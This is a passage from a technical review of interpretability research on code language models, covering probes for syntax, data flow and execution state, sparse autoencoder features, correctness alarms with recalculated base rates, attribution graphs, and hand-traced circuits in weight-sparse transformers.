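The gap between trained and untrained models is strong evidence that the probe does not do all the parsing itself. But most of that gap is already present with RoBERTa, which was trained on books and Wikipedia. On Python, RoBERTa scores 0.31 above the untrained network, and GraphCodeBERT scores only 0.07 above RoBERTa. RoBERTa even beat CodeBERTa, a code model with half as many layers, on Python and JavaScript. These results are weak support at best for the claim that a model trained only on code is easier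 to interpret than a general one. A model trained on ordinary text may learn enough about brackets, repetition and word order for a probe to reconstruct much of a program's tree.

Scores were highest in the middle layers of every model. The syntactic information fit in 64 to 128 dimensions, at most a sixth of the activation space. This compactness should help interpretability.

*Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) objects to inferring syntax from distances between activations at all. In one of its examples, the variable `a` in an `if` condition is two steps in the syntax tree from `b` in the same condition, and four steps from the `a` in a return statement. In CodeBERT's activations, however, the two occurrences of `a` are closer together (66 units) than `a` and `b` (85 units). The objection is weaker against AST-Probe, which transforms the activations before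 measuring distances, but the example suggests that a variable's name can strongly affect the raw activations.

### Scope, data flow and types

Troshin and Chirkova built eight tasks, seven in Java and one in Python, that range from syntax to meaning. The results below are for CodeT5, a code model with 220 million parameters, and each comes from a linear probe on the best-performing layer.

| What the probe had to decide | Simple predictor for comparison | CodeT5's error |
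|---|---|---|
| A token's position in the syntax tree | Most common position for that token | 1.3% |
| The depth of the whole tree | Number of tokens | 0.86 levels on average |
| Whether a variable is declared where it is used | Always "declared" | 1.4% |
| Whether someone swapped in the wrong variable | Word counts | 4.6% |
| Whether and how data flows between two tokens | Most common answer for that pair | 16.1% |
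| The original name of a renamed variable | Word counts | 16.2% |
| Whether a program solves a given problem | Word counts | 22.8% |
| Whether developers find the code readable | Word counts | 22.1% |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks have different base rates. The relevant measure is the lead over the simple predictor, which nearly vanished on the last two tasks. For the task of judging solutions, the researchers used 550 correct and 384 incorrect submissions to one programming contest problem, which asks whether every character in a string has an identical neighbour. Always answering "correct" would be wrong 41% of the time. Counting words did almost as well as probing the models, and BERT, which was trained on ordinary text, did about as well as the code models. On the other six tasks, BERT did worse than the code models.

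Ma and colleagues tested several kinds of program relation separately. In `total`, the addition has a control dependency on the `if`, which decides whether it runs, and a data dependency on `p`. Control flow links each statement to those that can run next. They scored their probes with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing, whatever the base rate, and 1 for a perfect probe. CodeBERT scored above 0.6 on both kinds of dependency, though it was trained without information about data flow. Control flow had the lowest scores for every kind of model. Control dependencies probably scored higher in large part because they mostly follow the nesting of the code, so a probe can identify many of them from syntax alone.

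*TypeProbe* (2026) tests for a variable's type, which neither suite covers. The choice of language matters in such tests because a Java declaration usually states the type, so a probe may only have to find the word `int`. In Python, where programmers often leave types out, the model would have to infer the type from how the program uses the variable.

Larger models did better on some of these properties but not on most. Troshin and Chirkova compared CodeT5 with a version about a quarter of its size. The larger model made fewer errors on the tasks about declared variables (1.4% against 2.5%), swapped variables (4.6% against 6.4%) and renamed variables (16.2% against 20.8%), but the two were about equal on most of the other tasks. Ma and colleagues tested two much larger code models, StarCoder and Code Llama, and found no clear advantage over models the size of CodeBERT. They attribute this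 to the bigger activation space, which holds so much else that the information is harder to pick out.

Further training could make the properties harder to read. When Troshin and Chirkova trained one code model further to detect defects or duplicate code, its activations lost much of the information their probes had found. Training it to translate Python into Java caused almost no loss. The losses count against a simple version of the specialisation reading, that further training on code makes a general model easier to interpret. However, the tasks were narrow and the starting model was already a code model.

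### Run-time state

Syntax and data flow are properties of the program text, while run-time state also depends on the input. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) tested whether a model can learn to track state without seeing it. The study used Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid, and kept only five commands, with no loops or conditionals.

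The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 examples. Each example contained five pairs of grids, showing the robot's world before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The examples did not include the states in between. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote for new pairs of grids were correct.

While the model wrote, an interpreter ran each command and recorded the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. Probes predicted these properties from the model's activations, averaged over all layers. Mean accuracy across the three properties was 63.2% for a linear probe, 79.1% for a probe with one hidden layer and 82.3% for one with two. In the second half of training, probe accuracy and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

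But the activations might contain only the starting grids and a list of commands, with the probe computing the robot's state from them. Ordinary control tasks can't test this, because random labels also destroy the rules by which one command follows another. Jin and Rinard instead changed what the commands meant, ran the same programs under the new meanings, and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the model's original activations.

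A robot that starts facing north and runs the program `turnRight, move` normally ends one square to the east, facing east. If left and right swap meanings, it ends one square to the west, facing west. In the more drastic version, `turnRight` means "move" and `move` means "turn left", so the robot ends one square to the north, facing west. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn any of these rules about equally well.

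| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The real meanings were easier to read than the altered ones in every case, which is good evidence that the model represented something about the robot's state, though it is harder to say how much. The strongest probe lost only 1.7 points when left and right changed places. The drop could be this small even if the model computed much of the state itself, because a probe that can read the true state can often derive the altered one from it. With left and right swapped, the robot's path is a mirror image unless an obstacle gets in the way.

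The control also revealed a misleading result from early in training, when the model wrote the same program of nine `pickMarker` commands whatever the grids showed. Probes could score well in this period because there was so little to track, but they scored equally well with left and right swapped.

Jin and Rinard also ruled out simple recall. Every training program had at least six commands, so the model had never seen the states that result from one to five commands, but the probes could read those states too. They also found that the activations predict states the program has not reached yet, though the evidence for this is weaker. Two commands ahead, the strongest probe was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 75.6% for assuming that the state would not change. One command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

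Programs in real languages are much harder for a model to track than Karel programs. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model from 2024, for the full state of a Python program after its next line ran. It was right 10.6% of the time, and 96.3% after further training on recorded runs. The test measured only the model's answers, so its activations may have contained more information about the program's state than the first figure suggests. Still, the large improvement suggests that training on program text alone gave the model little practice in following a program's execution.

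### Concept layers and language-specific neurons

In *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025), Yin, Gu and Shen studied two larger models, the general Llama 3.1 8B and the code-specialised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They looked for "concept layers", where activations reflect what a program does rather than how it is written. To find these layers, they measured how similar the activations were for a program before and after renaming, and for solutions to the same problem in different languages. They also trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the type of syntax node each token belonged to.

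Similarity was high in layers 8 to 15 of Llama and layers 31 to 43 of Qwen, roughly the middle of each network. The syntax probe did worst in the same regions, at layer 9 of Llama and layer 36 of Qwen, and better before and after them. Yin and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn a program into a form that depends little on its programming language, and that later layers turn it back into syntax.

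High similarity alone would be weak evidence, since activations in some layers may be similar for all programs. Detecting duplicate code is a stronger test because it requires distinguishing equivalent programs from different ones. Using only the similarity of activations in a concept layer, Yin and colleagues reached an F1 score of 0.82 with Llama and about 0.86 with Qwen. When they asked the same models directly, the scores were 0.68 and 0.77.

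The syntax result is less secure because the researchers report no comparison with control labels or an untrained network for that probe. It also conflicts with AST-Probe, which found the most syntax in the middle layers, and with Ma and colleagues, who found that a token's syntactic role was generally easier to read in deeper layers. The models and exact labels differ between these studies, so there is no general answer to which layer holds the syntax.

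Yin and colleagues also looked for neurons that serve a single programming language. They scored each neuron $n$ for a language $L$ by

$$\mathrm{PLS}(n, L) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in D_L}\big[\,|a_n(s)| \cdot |\nabla_{a_n(s)}\,\ell(s)|\,\big],$$

where $a_n(s)$ is the neuron's activation on a code sample $s$ from the set $D_L$, and $\ell(s)$ is the model's prediction error. The score is high if the neuron is strongly active and a small change in it would affect the error. They then switched off the selected neurons and, for comparison, the same number of random ones. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one of three attempts passed all tests.

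| Model | Neurons switched off | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 46.3% | 40.9% | 34.8% |
| | Python-specific | 7.9% | 9.2% | 26.8% |
| | Random | 37.8% | 37.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | None | 76.8% | 98.2% | 71.3% |
| | Python-specific | 43.9% | 97.0% | 68.3% |
| | Random | 54.9% | 82.3% | 51.8% |

In Llama, the neurons chosen for Python were nearly as important for JavaScript. In Qwen, switching off the Python neurons had almost no effect on JavaScript, so Qwen, the code model, seems to keep the two languages more separate. The code-only and specialisation readings predict this kind of difference. But Qwen is also four times as large and comes from another developer, so specialisation in code may not be the cause.

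Intervention matters because neurons can activate selectively for a language without the model needing them for it. An earlier method chose neurons only by how selectively they activated for each language. When Yin and colleagues switched off the neurons it had identified as specific to Java, Llama's score on Java rose from 49.4% to 51.5%. Switching off the neurons chosen by their own method lowered the score to 27.4%.

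### How a high score can mislead

A probe can succeed by using surface clues. One sign of this is that a simple text-based predictor does almost as well, as in Troshin and Chirkova's task of judging solutions. Another is that the probe's score falls when the researcher hides the clue. When Troshin and Chirkova hid punctuation from a code model, its probe scores fell to about BERT's level or lower on almost every task. Renaming variables mattered much less, except when the task was to guess a name. A probe that still scores well with some clues hidden may be using others. In the test of variable roles described earlier, the probes did well with neutral names but usually still predicted a role after an edit had removed it.

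A probe can also rely on information about the task rather than the program. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a linear probe can predict from the prompt alone whether the code a model will write is correct. No program exists at that point, and the probe may be detecting how difficult the problem is.

A powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the activations. The warning signs are a large gain from adding hidden layers and a high score on control labels. Troshin and Chirkova's larger probe clearly beat their linear one only on data flow. Either the model stores data flow in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the larger probe worked it out from other information, and their experiment can't distinguish the two. Using only linear probes avoids some false positives but misses real information.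 In Jin and Rinard's experiment, a linear probe got the robot's direction right only about half the time, compared with 75% to 89% for the strongest probe. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026) notes that researchers have also examined activations without training a classifier, using a method called DirectProbe.

Even a well-controlled probe may detect information that the model never uses. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that an outside classifier's success does not establish that the model's own later layers can extract the same information. Only intervening on the activations can show whether the model uses it. Jin and Rinard describe a study of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to find the board position in the model's activations, then edited it, and the model's next moves fitted the edited board.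 The experiments on syntax trees, data flow and Karel include no such intervention. Yin and colleagues did switch off neurons, but they chose them for their effect on a language, not because a probe had found syntax there. An intervention that doesn't change the model's output is harder to interpret, because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

This affects what an overseer can conclude from an alarm. A probe may correctly flag unchecked user input in a program even if the model doesn't use that information. In that case, the alarm doesn't explain why the model wrote the code, and the model could start writing different code without any change in what the probe reads.

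## Naming features inside a model and using them to flag faulty code

Researchers choose in advance which properties a probe tests for, but they have to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features after finding them. The most useful feature for an overseer would be one that activates when code is wrong.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The sparse autoencoder described earlier turns an activation list $x$ into features $f$ and computes a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from them. Its penalty on the sum of the features makes them too weak. Suppose one feature at strength 10 would rebuild $x$ exactly, and the penalty is 2 per unit of strength. Training then minimises $(10 - f)^2 + 2f$, which is lowest at $f = 9$.

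Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, avoids this with a fixed charge for every active feature:

$$f_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } z = W_e x + b_e,$$

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_0.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is a threshold learned for feature $i$, and $\lVert f \rVert_0$ is the number of active features. The penalty is now the same at strength 9 as at strength 10, so the feature in the example ends up at 10.

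A low loss means that a few features rebuild the activations well, but the model itself may use different features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, describes two common mismatches. In splitting, the autoencoder spreads one concept over several features. In absorption, a specialised feature takes over part of a broader one. For example, a feature for opening brackets might be inactive on the bracket in `print(` because a separate feature for `print(` already covers it. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the property is absent.

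Training autoencoders also takes a lot of computation. *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) reports that Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, with 4 to 16 billion tokens per autoencoder. This helps explain why much of the work on code uses small Gemma models, for which anyone can download trained autoencoders.

### How features get their labels

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the usual procedure for labelling features and scoring the labels:

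1. Run the model over a large collection of text and save the passages on which the feature is most active.
2. Show these passages to a language model, which writes a description such as "opening round brackets".
3. Give a language model the description and some further passages. In the "detection" test, it has to pick the passages that contain a token on which the feature is active. In the "fuzzing" test, some tokens are marked, and it has to judge whether the marks are in the right places.
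4. Compare its answers with the feature's real activations.

The score is often an AUROC, which is the chance that a random positive case ranks above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A feature for opening brackets is easy to label because a single token determines whether it should be active. For code, a parser can do step 3, checking the description against millions of tokens.

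A feature for "this code is wrong" is much harder to identify. The function `total` from the first section adds up the prices below a limit, which is correct if the user asked for that and wrong if the user also wanted prices equal to the limit. The feature would therefore have to depend on the request as well as the code. Wrong programs also have little text in common, since one may contain a wrong operator while another solves the wrong problem. The passages from step 1 could easily share something else, such as unfinished code, and the description would then be about that. The language model in step 3 would also have to identify which programs are wrong, which usually requires a specification or tests.

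Features for a topic, such as a particular library, lie between these two cases, and researchers can check them by intervening on the model. In *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024) did this with single neurons in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position separately. They studied PolyCoder, trained only on code, and CodeGen-Mono, trained first on general text, then code in six languages, and finally Python. For each of 327,680 neurons, they collected the 50 snippets that activated it most. They then switched off the neurons whose snippets included a call to a given library.

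Switching off the neurons for the Python library NumPy cut CodeGen-Mono's accuracy on the token after `np.` from 61% to 41%. On code that didn't use NumPy, accuracy fell only from 62% to 58%. The effect was less specific in Java, where switching off PolyCoder's neurons for `.get(` lowered accuracy by 24 points on that call and 11 points on other code. These neurons matter for the calls they were matched to, but few of them can be devoted to one library. One matching snippet out of 50 was enough to select a neuron, and the search for NumPy selected 114,020 neurons, more than a third of the total.

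Haider and colleagues also found neurons in CodeGen-Mono that responded to unrelated things. One was active on code that reads data from a buffer, on a class declaration and on a comment about image dimensions. Further training on code had evidently not removed superposition. It may have reduced superposition, but Haider and colleagues didn't compare CodeGen-Mono with the model before that training.

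### High scores from untrained networks

Automated scores are good evidence of understanding only if they are low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of general models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the activations of each model and of copies with random weights, then scored 100 features from each autoencoder. Trained and random networks got similar scores in many settings, especially in the larger models.

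Another control suggests why. When the researchers gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared, scores fell to about the level of guessing. In an ordinary random network, a token always starts as the same list of numbers, and the random layers preserve much of that regularity. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for `(` even if the network hasn't learned what brackets do.

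Features from the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The scores did not reflect this difference. Reports of interpretable features in a code model should therefore include how they compare with features from a copy with random weights, and how many respond to more than one token.

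*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a related test that randomised the autoencoder instead of the model. An autoencoder whose feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values had an average interpretability score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one.

These results don't show that features from trained models are meaningless. Heap and colleagues mention an earlier study of chess models in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that board games differ from language because a useful concept in chess need not be rare. Code might resemble either chess or language in this respect, but the Pythia experiments used general text, so they don't show which. The answer would matter for the input reading, the claim that any model is easier to interpret while it processes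 code.

### Simple methods often do as well

Helping with a practical task is a harder test for features than having good descriptions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly on the general model Gemma 2 9B. Some probes used autoencoder features and others used the raw activations. For each task, they picked the best probe on validation data, once with the feature-based probes among the candidates and once without. Including the feature-based probes slightly lowered average test performance. It also didn't help on average with little training data, unbalanced classes or wrong labels.

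Probes that combined features from all tokens beat the standard probes on 19.6% of 60 tasks. That figure fell to 8.7% in a fairer comparison, where the standard probes could also use all tokens.

Some of the features had misleading descriptions. One was active on Italian topics, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another seemed to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the text into French, because it had detected the English phrase. A feature for a coding mistake could similarly be tied to one programming language.

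Features are still useful for exploration, since they can suggest properties that nobody thought to test, but even here autoencoders compete with methods that need less compute. Liu and Han used independent component analysis, a classical statistical method that looks for directions in which activations are distributed least like a bell curve. On three small models, it was competitive with public autoencoders in a standard probing test.

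### An alarm for wrong programs

Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that predict whether a program will be correct. They used Gemma-2-2b, a general model with about 2 billion parameters, and MBPP, a set of about 1,000 simple Python problems. Each prompt contained a problem description and three tests, and a program counted as wrong if it failed any of them.

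The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code, so the feature can't be detecting a bug in the program. They first dropped all features that were active on more than 2% of general text. They then compared each remaining feature's activations on problems the model got wrong and problems it got right:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{wrong}} - \mu_{\text{right}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{wrong}}^2 / N_{\text{wrong}} + \sigma_{\text{right}}^2 / N_{\text{right}}}}$$

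Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's non-zero activations, and $N$ is the number of programs. The researchers used the feature with the highest $t$ across all 26 layers as the error alarm. The same method with the signs reversed gave a feature for correct code. Since the autoencoders contain more than 400,000 features, some will show a large difference by chance. To guard against this, the researchers selected features on half of the problems, set thresholds on a tenth and tested on the rest.

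The error feature reached an F1 of 0.821, while the feature for correct code reached only 0.504. Tahimic and Cheng conclude that models represent wrong code as a detectable anomaly but have no matching representation of correctness. They suggest using the error feature to flag programs for review.

#### Checking the base rate

F1 combines precision $P$, the share of alarms that are right, with recall $R$, the share of wrong programs that set off the alarm. Now consider a rule that flags every program without looking at it. Its recall is 1, and its precision is simply the share of wrong programs, $p$:

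$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2p}{1 + p}$$

Gemma-2-2b solved 29.9% of the problems, so $p$ is 0.701 and the rule's F1 is 0.824. That is slightly better than the alarm.

The alarm's precision was 0.703 and its recall 0.985. All the reported percentages fit a test set of 388 programs, 272 of them wrong, which gives the following counts:

| | Wrong programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 268 | 113 |
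| No alarm | 4 | 3 |

The alarm flagged 381 of the 388 programs. A reviewer who followed it would have skipped only the other seven, four of which were wrong.

The same calculation changes how the other results look:

| What the feature predicts | Share of such cases | Feature's F1 | F1 of always predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code, original model | 70.1% | 0.821 | 0.824 |
| Wrong code, model trained to follow instructions | 61.6% | 0.772 | 0.762 |
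| Correct code, original model | 29.9% | 0.504 | 0.460 |

The feature for correct code beats its trivial rule by a wider margin than the error feature beats its own in either model. It also flags errors better than the error feature does. By the same reconstruction, it failed to predict success for 123 programs, and 103 of those (84%) were wrong. The gap between 0.821 and 0.504 therefore mostly reflects how often the model failed, and is not evidence that the model represents errors better than correctness.

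Tahimic and Cheng also report that the alarm's F1 rose to as much as 0.986 at higher temperatures, which make the model's choice of tokens more random. They interpret this as evidence of robustness. But flagging every program would give the same F1 if about 97% of the programs were wrong, which is plausible for a small model at a temperature of 1.4. The paper doesn't give the share of wrong programs at these temperatures, so the figure isn't evidence that the alarm works well.

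Both features still have an AUROC of about 0.6. AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or the threshold, so this is a real but weak signal. A linear probe can do much better from the same position in the prompt. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, a probe on a 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.881 on 444 programming problems. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of length was removed. The models and problems differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an alarm with an AUROC of 0.6 should at least outperform prompt length.

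#### Steering the model towards correct code

Tahimic and Cheng also tried to improve the programs by steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes. They chose the feature whose frequency of activation differed most between correct and wrong programs. Steering fixed 4.04% of the wrong programs and broke 14.66% of the correct ones, or 11 fixed and 17 broken in the reconstructed test set.

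They propose steering only when the alarm predicts an error. This would hardly help at the reported threshold, because the alarm also went off for 113 of the 116 correct programs.

In another experiment, removing the direction from the model's weights broke 83.6% of the correct programs, compared with 19.0% for an unrelated feature, so the direction matters. But the altered model often wrote only comments or nothing at all, and steering with the feature mainly raised the probability of spaces, tabs and comments. The feature may have more to do with producing code in the usual format than with making it correct.

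### Reading correctness from finished programs

A monitor has more information if it reads activations after the model has written a program. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) studied this without an autoencoder in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. One of their methods finds a direction by subtracting the average activations for incorrect programs from the average for correct ones. A new program scores higher the further its activations lie along that direction. In earlier work, researchers using such directions picked a correct program out of four candidates in 41% to 63% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark.

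The new study compared 576 combinations of method, prompt, token position, data and model. The models were the general Mistral 7B and three code-specialised models of similar size, including Code Llama. No combination was best throughout, and the best model differed between the two benchmarks. This is some evidence against the idea that further training on code makes a model easier to interpret, but it is indirect because the study didn't compare any code model with the general model it came from.

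Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that the directions picked up irrelevant differences, because correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem often also differ in style and variable names. So they made pairs of programs that differed only in a single bug, such as `==` changed to `!=`. On one benchmark, the resulting direction separated these pairs with high accuracy but did not carry over to ranking model-written programs. This may be because a mechanical edit makes code look unusual in a way that a model's own mistakes do not.

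Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, ran a similar test with autoencoder features. They fed buggy and fixed versions of Java functions to two general models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. They then trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on the features that changed most between the two versions. For comparison, they trained classifiers on word counts and fine-tuned three other language models for the task. They did not test a classifier on the raw activations, so the results can't show what the autoencoder contributed.

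Half of the functions had bugs, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67.

| Dataset | Pairs of functions | Best F1 with autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java (recent real bugs) | 90 | 0.89 |
| Defects4J (real bugs) | 488 | 0.76 |
| HumanEval (artificial bugs) | 162 | 0.67 |

The result on HumanEval is no better than flagging everything. The 0.89 on GitBug-Java is likely to be partly luck, because the test set has only about 36 functions and the score is the best from trying every layer and several numbers of features. On Defects4J, which gives the most reliable figure, the features beat the other methods.

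It is less clear what the features detect. One of the two that Melo and colleagues illustrate comes from Gemma's first layer, where activations still depend heavily on individual tokens. Fixes also tend to leave traces, such as an added check for missing values, that can be recognised without understanding the bug. The researchers cite Heap's results and warn that their own features may reflect superficial patterns. They did not compare their classifiers with static analysers, the standard bug-finding tools.

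### Predicting errors from attribution graphs

Looking at single features may miss errors that show up in how features interact. In *CodeCircuit*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next token. They had a version of Gemma 2 2B write programs for the MBPP problems in Python, Java and C++, then built one graph for each line of code.

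The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The graph also has nodes for the part of the computation that the transcoders miss. The researchers measured properties of each graph, such as the number of active features, the density of connections and the influence of the part the transcoders miss. They then trained a classifier to predict from these measurements whether the line was correct.

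The baselines used the model's confidence in its tokens or the way its activations changed between layers. The table shows AUROC.

| Test language | Best baseline | Classifier trained on the same language | Classifier trained on another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.53–0.55 |
| Java | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.62 |
| C++ | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.57–0.59 |

When the classifier is trained and tested on the same language, the graphs are much more informative than these baselines. Most of that advantage disappears when it is tested on another language, although He and colleagues describe the signal as robust across languages. They compared transfer only with the model's confidence in its most likely token. On C++, a classifier trained on Java barely beats the best baseline in the table, and one trained on Python does worse than that baseline. The problems were the same in all three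 languages, so a general signature of errors in the model's computation should have transferred better.

The labelling method raises a further doubt. The researchers had GPT-4o judge each line and told it to mark every line after the first violation of the task as wrong, even if the later line was fine in itself. Later lines are therefore more likely to be labelled wrong. They also tend to have more active features, because every earlier token adds its own. So the classifier could do fairly well just by detecting how far down the program a line is. This would also fit the finding that AUROC rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. The study doesn't include a baseline that uses only the line number, which would have tested this explanation, or a linear probe.

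Even if its results are taken at face value, the classifier would produce many false alarms. To catch 95% of the wrong Python lines, it also had to flag 78% of the correct ones. In the full Python dataset, 18.4% of lines were wrong. At that rate, checking 1,000 lines would produce about 810 alarms, of which about 175 would be for lines that were wrong.

He and colleagues also tried to show that the features cause the errors. In one example, the model was writing a binary search, which repeatedly halves the search range. It wrote `high = mid` instead of `high = mid - 1`, which can make the loop run forever. When the researchers suppressed one feature, which they interpreted as a "greedy matching" heuristic, the model wrote the correct line. This shows that the feature affected the output in this case, but it is weak evidence that the feature represents greedy matching, because almost any disturbance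 fixes some programs. When Tahimic and Cheng removed an unrelated feature from their model as a control, 5.5% of the wrong programs became correct.

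## Tracing how a model completes a piece of code

Suppressing a feature, as He and colleagues did, can show that it affects the output, but not how the model arrives at its answer. A circuit should also explain how, by tracing what each component passes to the next, ideally in enough detail for a reader to work out the answer by hand.

### Why ordinary weights are hard to read

A network's weights are the parameters that connect its components. Superposition makes it unreliable to read them like source code, taking a large weight from A to B as a sign that A matters for B. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. After "IN" in a capitalised word such as ACETYLCHOLINE, the strongest direct connection from "IN" to the output promotes the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The connection is only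 a side effect of superposition, and other connections normally outweigh it.

Such interference weights are common. The researchers wrote out every direct connection between the model's tokens, positions, features and outputs, which turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections. Removing the least effective 70% raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats (about 0.014 bits) per token. But the size of a connection was a poor guide to whether it helped, so the useful ones could not be found just by looking for large weights.

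### Training a model with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided this problem by training models to have few connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a full network and lowered the number of nonzero weights over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 in 1,000 weights remained. They also set three quarters of the activations to zero at most points in the network. An ordinary model, in which nearly all weights are nonzero, is called dense.

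The models are strictly code models, trained only on Python written by two versions of GPT-4. Of the 35 billion training tokens, 10 billion came from a collection of especially simple and repetitive programs, which the researchers hoped would make circuits easier to find.

They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens. In one, it has to continue a loop header with `in` or a colon, depending on whether the loop began with `for` or `while`. In another, it has to use a file's name to predict whether the program should open the file for reading or writing. The tasks use pairs of nearly identical prompts, so the circuit has to detect the detail that determines the answer.

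To find the circuit for a task, the researchers pruned the model:

1. They divided the model into nodes, which are single neurons or single channels (individual numbers that a layer reads, writes or uses for attention). An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.
2. They gave each node a switch. Switching a node off fixes it at its average over the training text, a method called mean ablation.
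3. They trained the switches to keep the task error low with as few nodes as possible, while the model's own weights stayed the same.
4. They took the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than circuits in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. The circuits could still perform their tasks when the researchers switched off the rest of the model, and performance collapsed when they switched off only the circuit. The circuits were therefore both sufficient and necessary for the tasks, at least under mean ablation.

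Making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both.

A circuit's size is only an indirect measure of how easy it is to understand, so Gao and colleagues also worked out three circuits by hand, spending about one researcher-day on each. Because they chose circuits that looked simple, the three examples below are probably easier to follow than most.

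### Closing a string

A Python string must end with the same kind of quote it opens with. After `print("hello`, the model has to choose between `")` and `')`.

The circuit does this with one attention head and two neurons. For each token, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The better a later token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies to the later position.

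1. The first layer computes two numbers from the opening token. The "quote detector" is positive for both `("` and `('`. The "quote type" is positive for `("` and negative for `('`.
2. Ten layers later, the head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening quote and copies its type.
3. A positive result favours `")`, and a negative one favours `')`.

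The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges in total, so most of their connections are used for something other than this task. Gao and colleagues think 41 is few enough for someone to find the circuit without having the task in mind. They also checked what the circuit's nodes respond to in the rest of the training text, and found that some, but not all, had a single meaning everywhere.

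The task covers only strings that start right after an opening parenthesis, because the tokenizer always treats the parenthesis and the quote mark as one token. The circuit therefore shows how the model copies one of two tokens, and the model may use other components for a string that starts after an equals sign.

### Counting brackets

In the second task, the model has to end a list with `]` if it is flat and with `]]` if it is a list inside a list. The circuit does this by taking an average, whereas a parser would keep a count, adding one at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket.

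The first step marks each opening bracket. In the second, an attention head averages these marks over all the text so far. Its queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so all $n$ tokens get the same weight, $1/n$. If $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for any other token, the result is

$$d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} o_j.$$

In the third step, another head compares $d$ with a threshold. It has an attention sink, a learned constant that absorbs the head's attention unless the signal is strong enough to compete. When $d$ is above the threshold, the head's output indicates a nested list, and the model writes `]]`.

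The average depends on both the length of the text and the number of brackets. The table shows the consequences, using made-up numbers and a threshold of 0.15.

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Flat (right) |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Nested (right) |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Flat (wrong) |
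| Flat list after a comment with a stray `[` | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Nested (wrong) |

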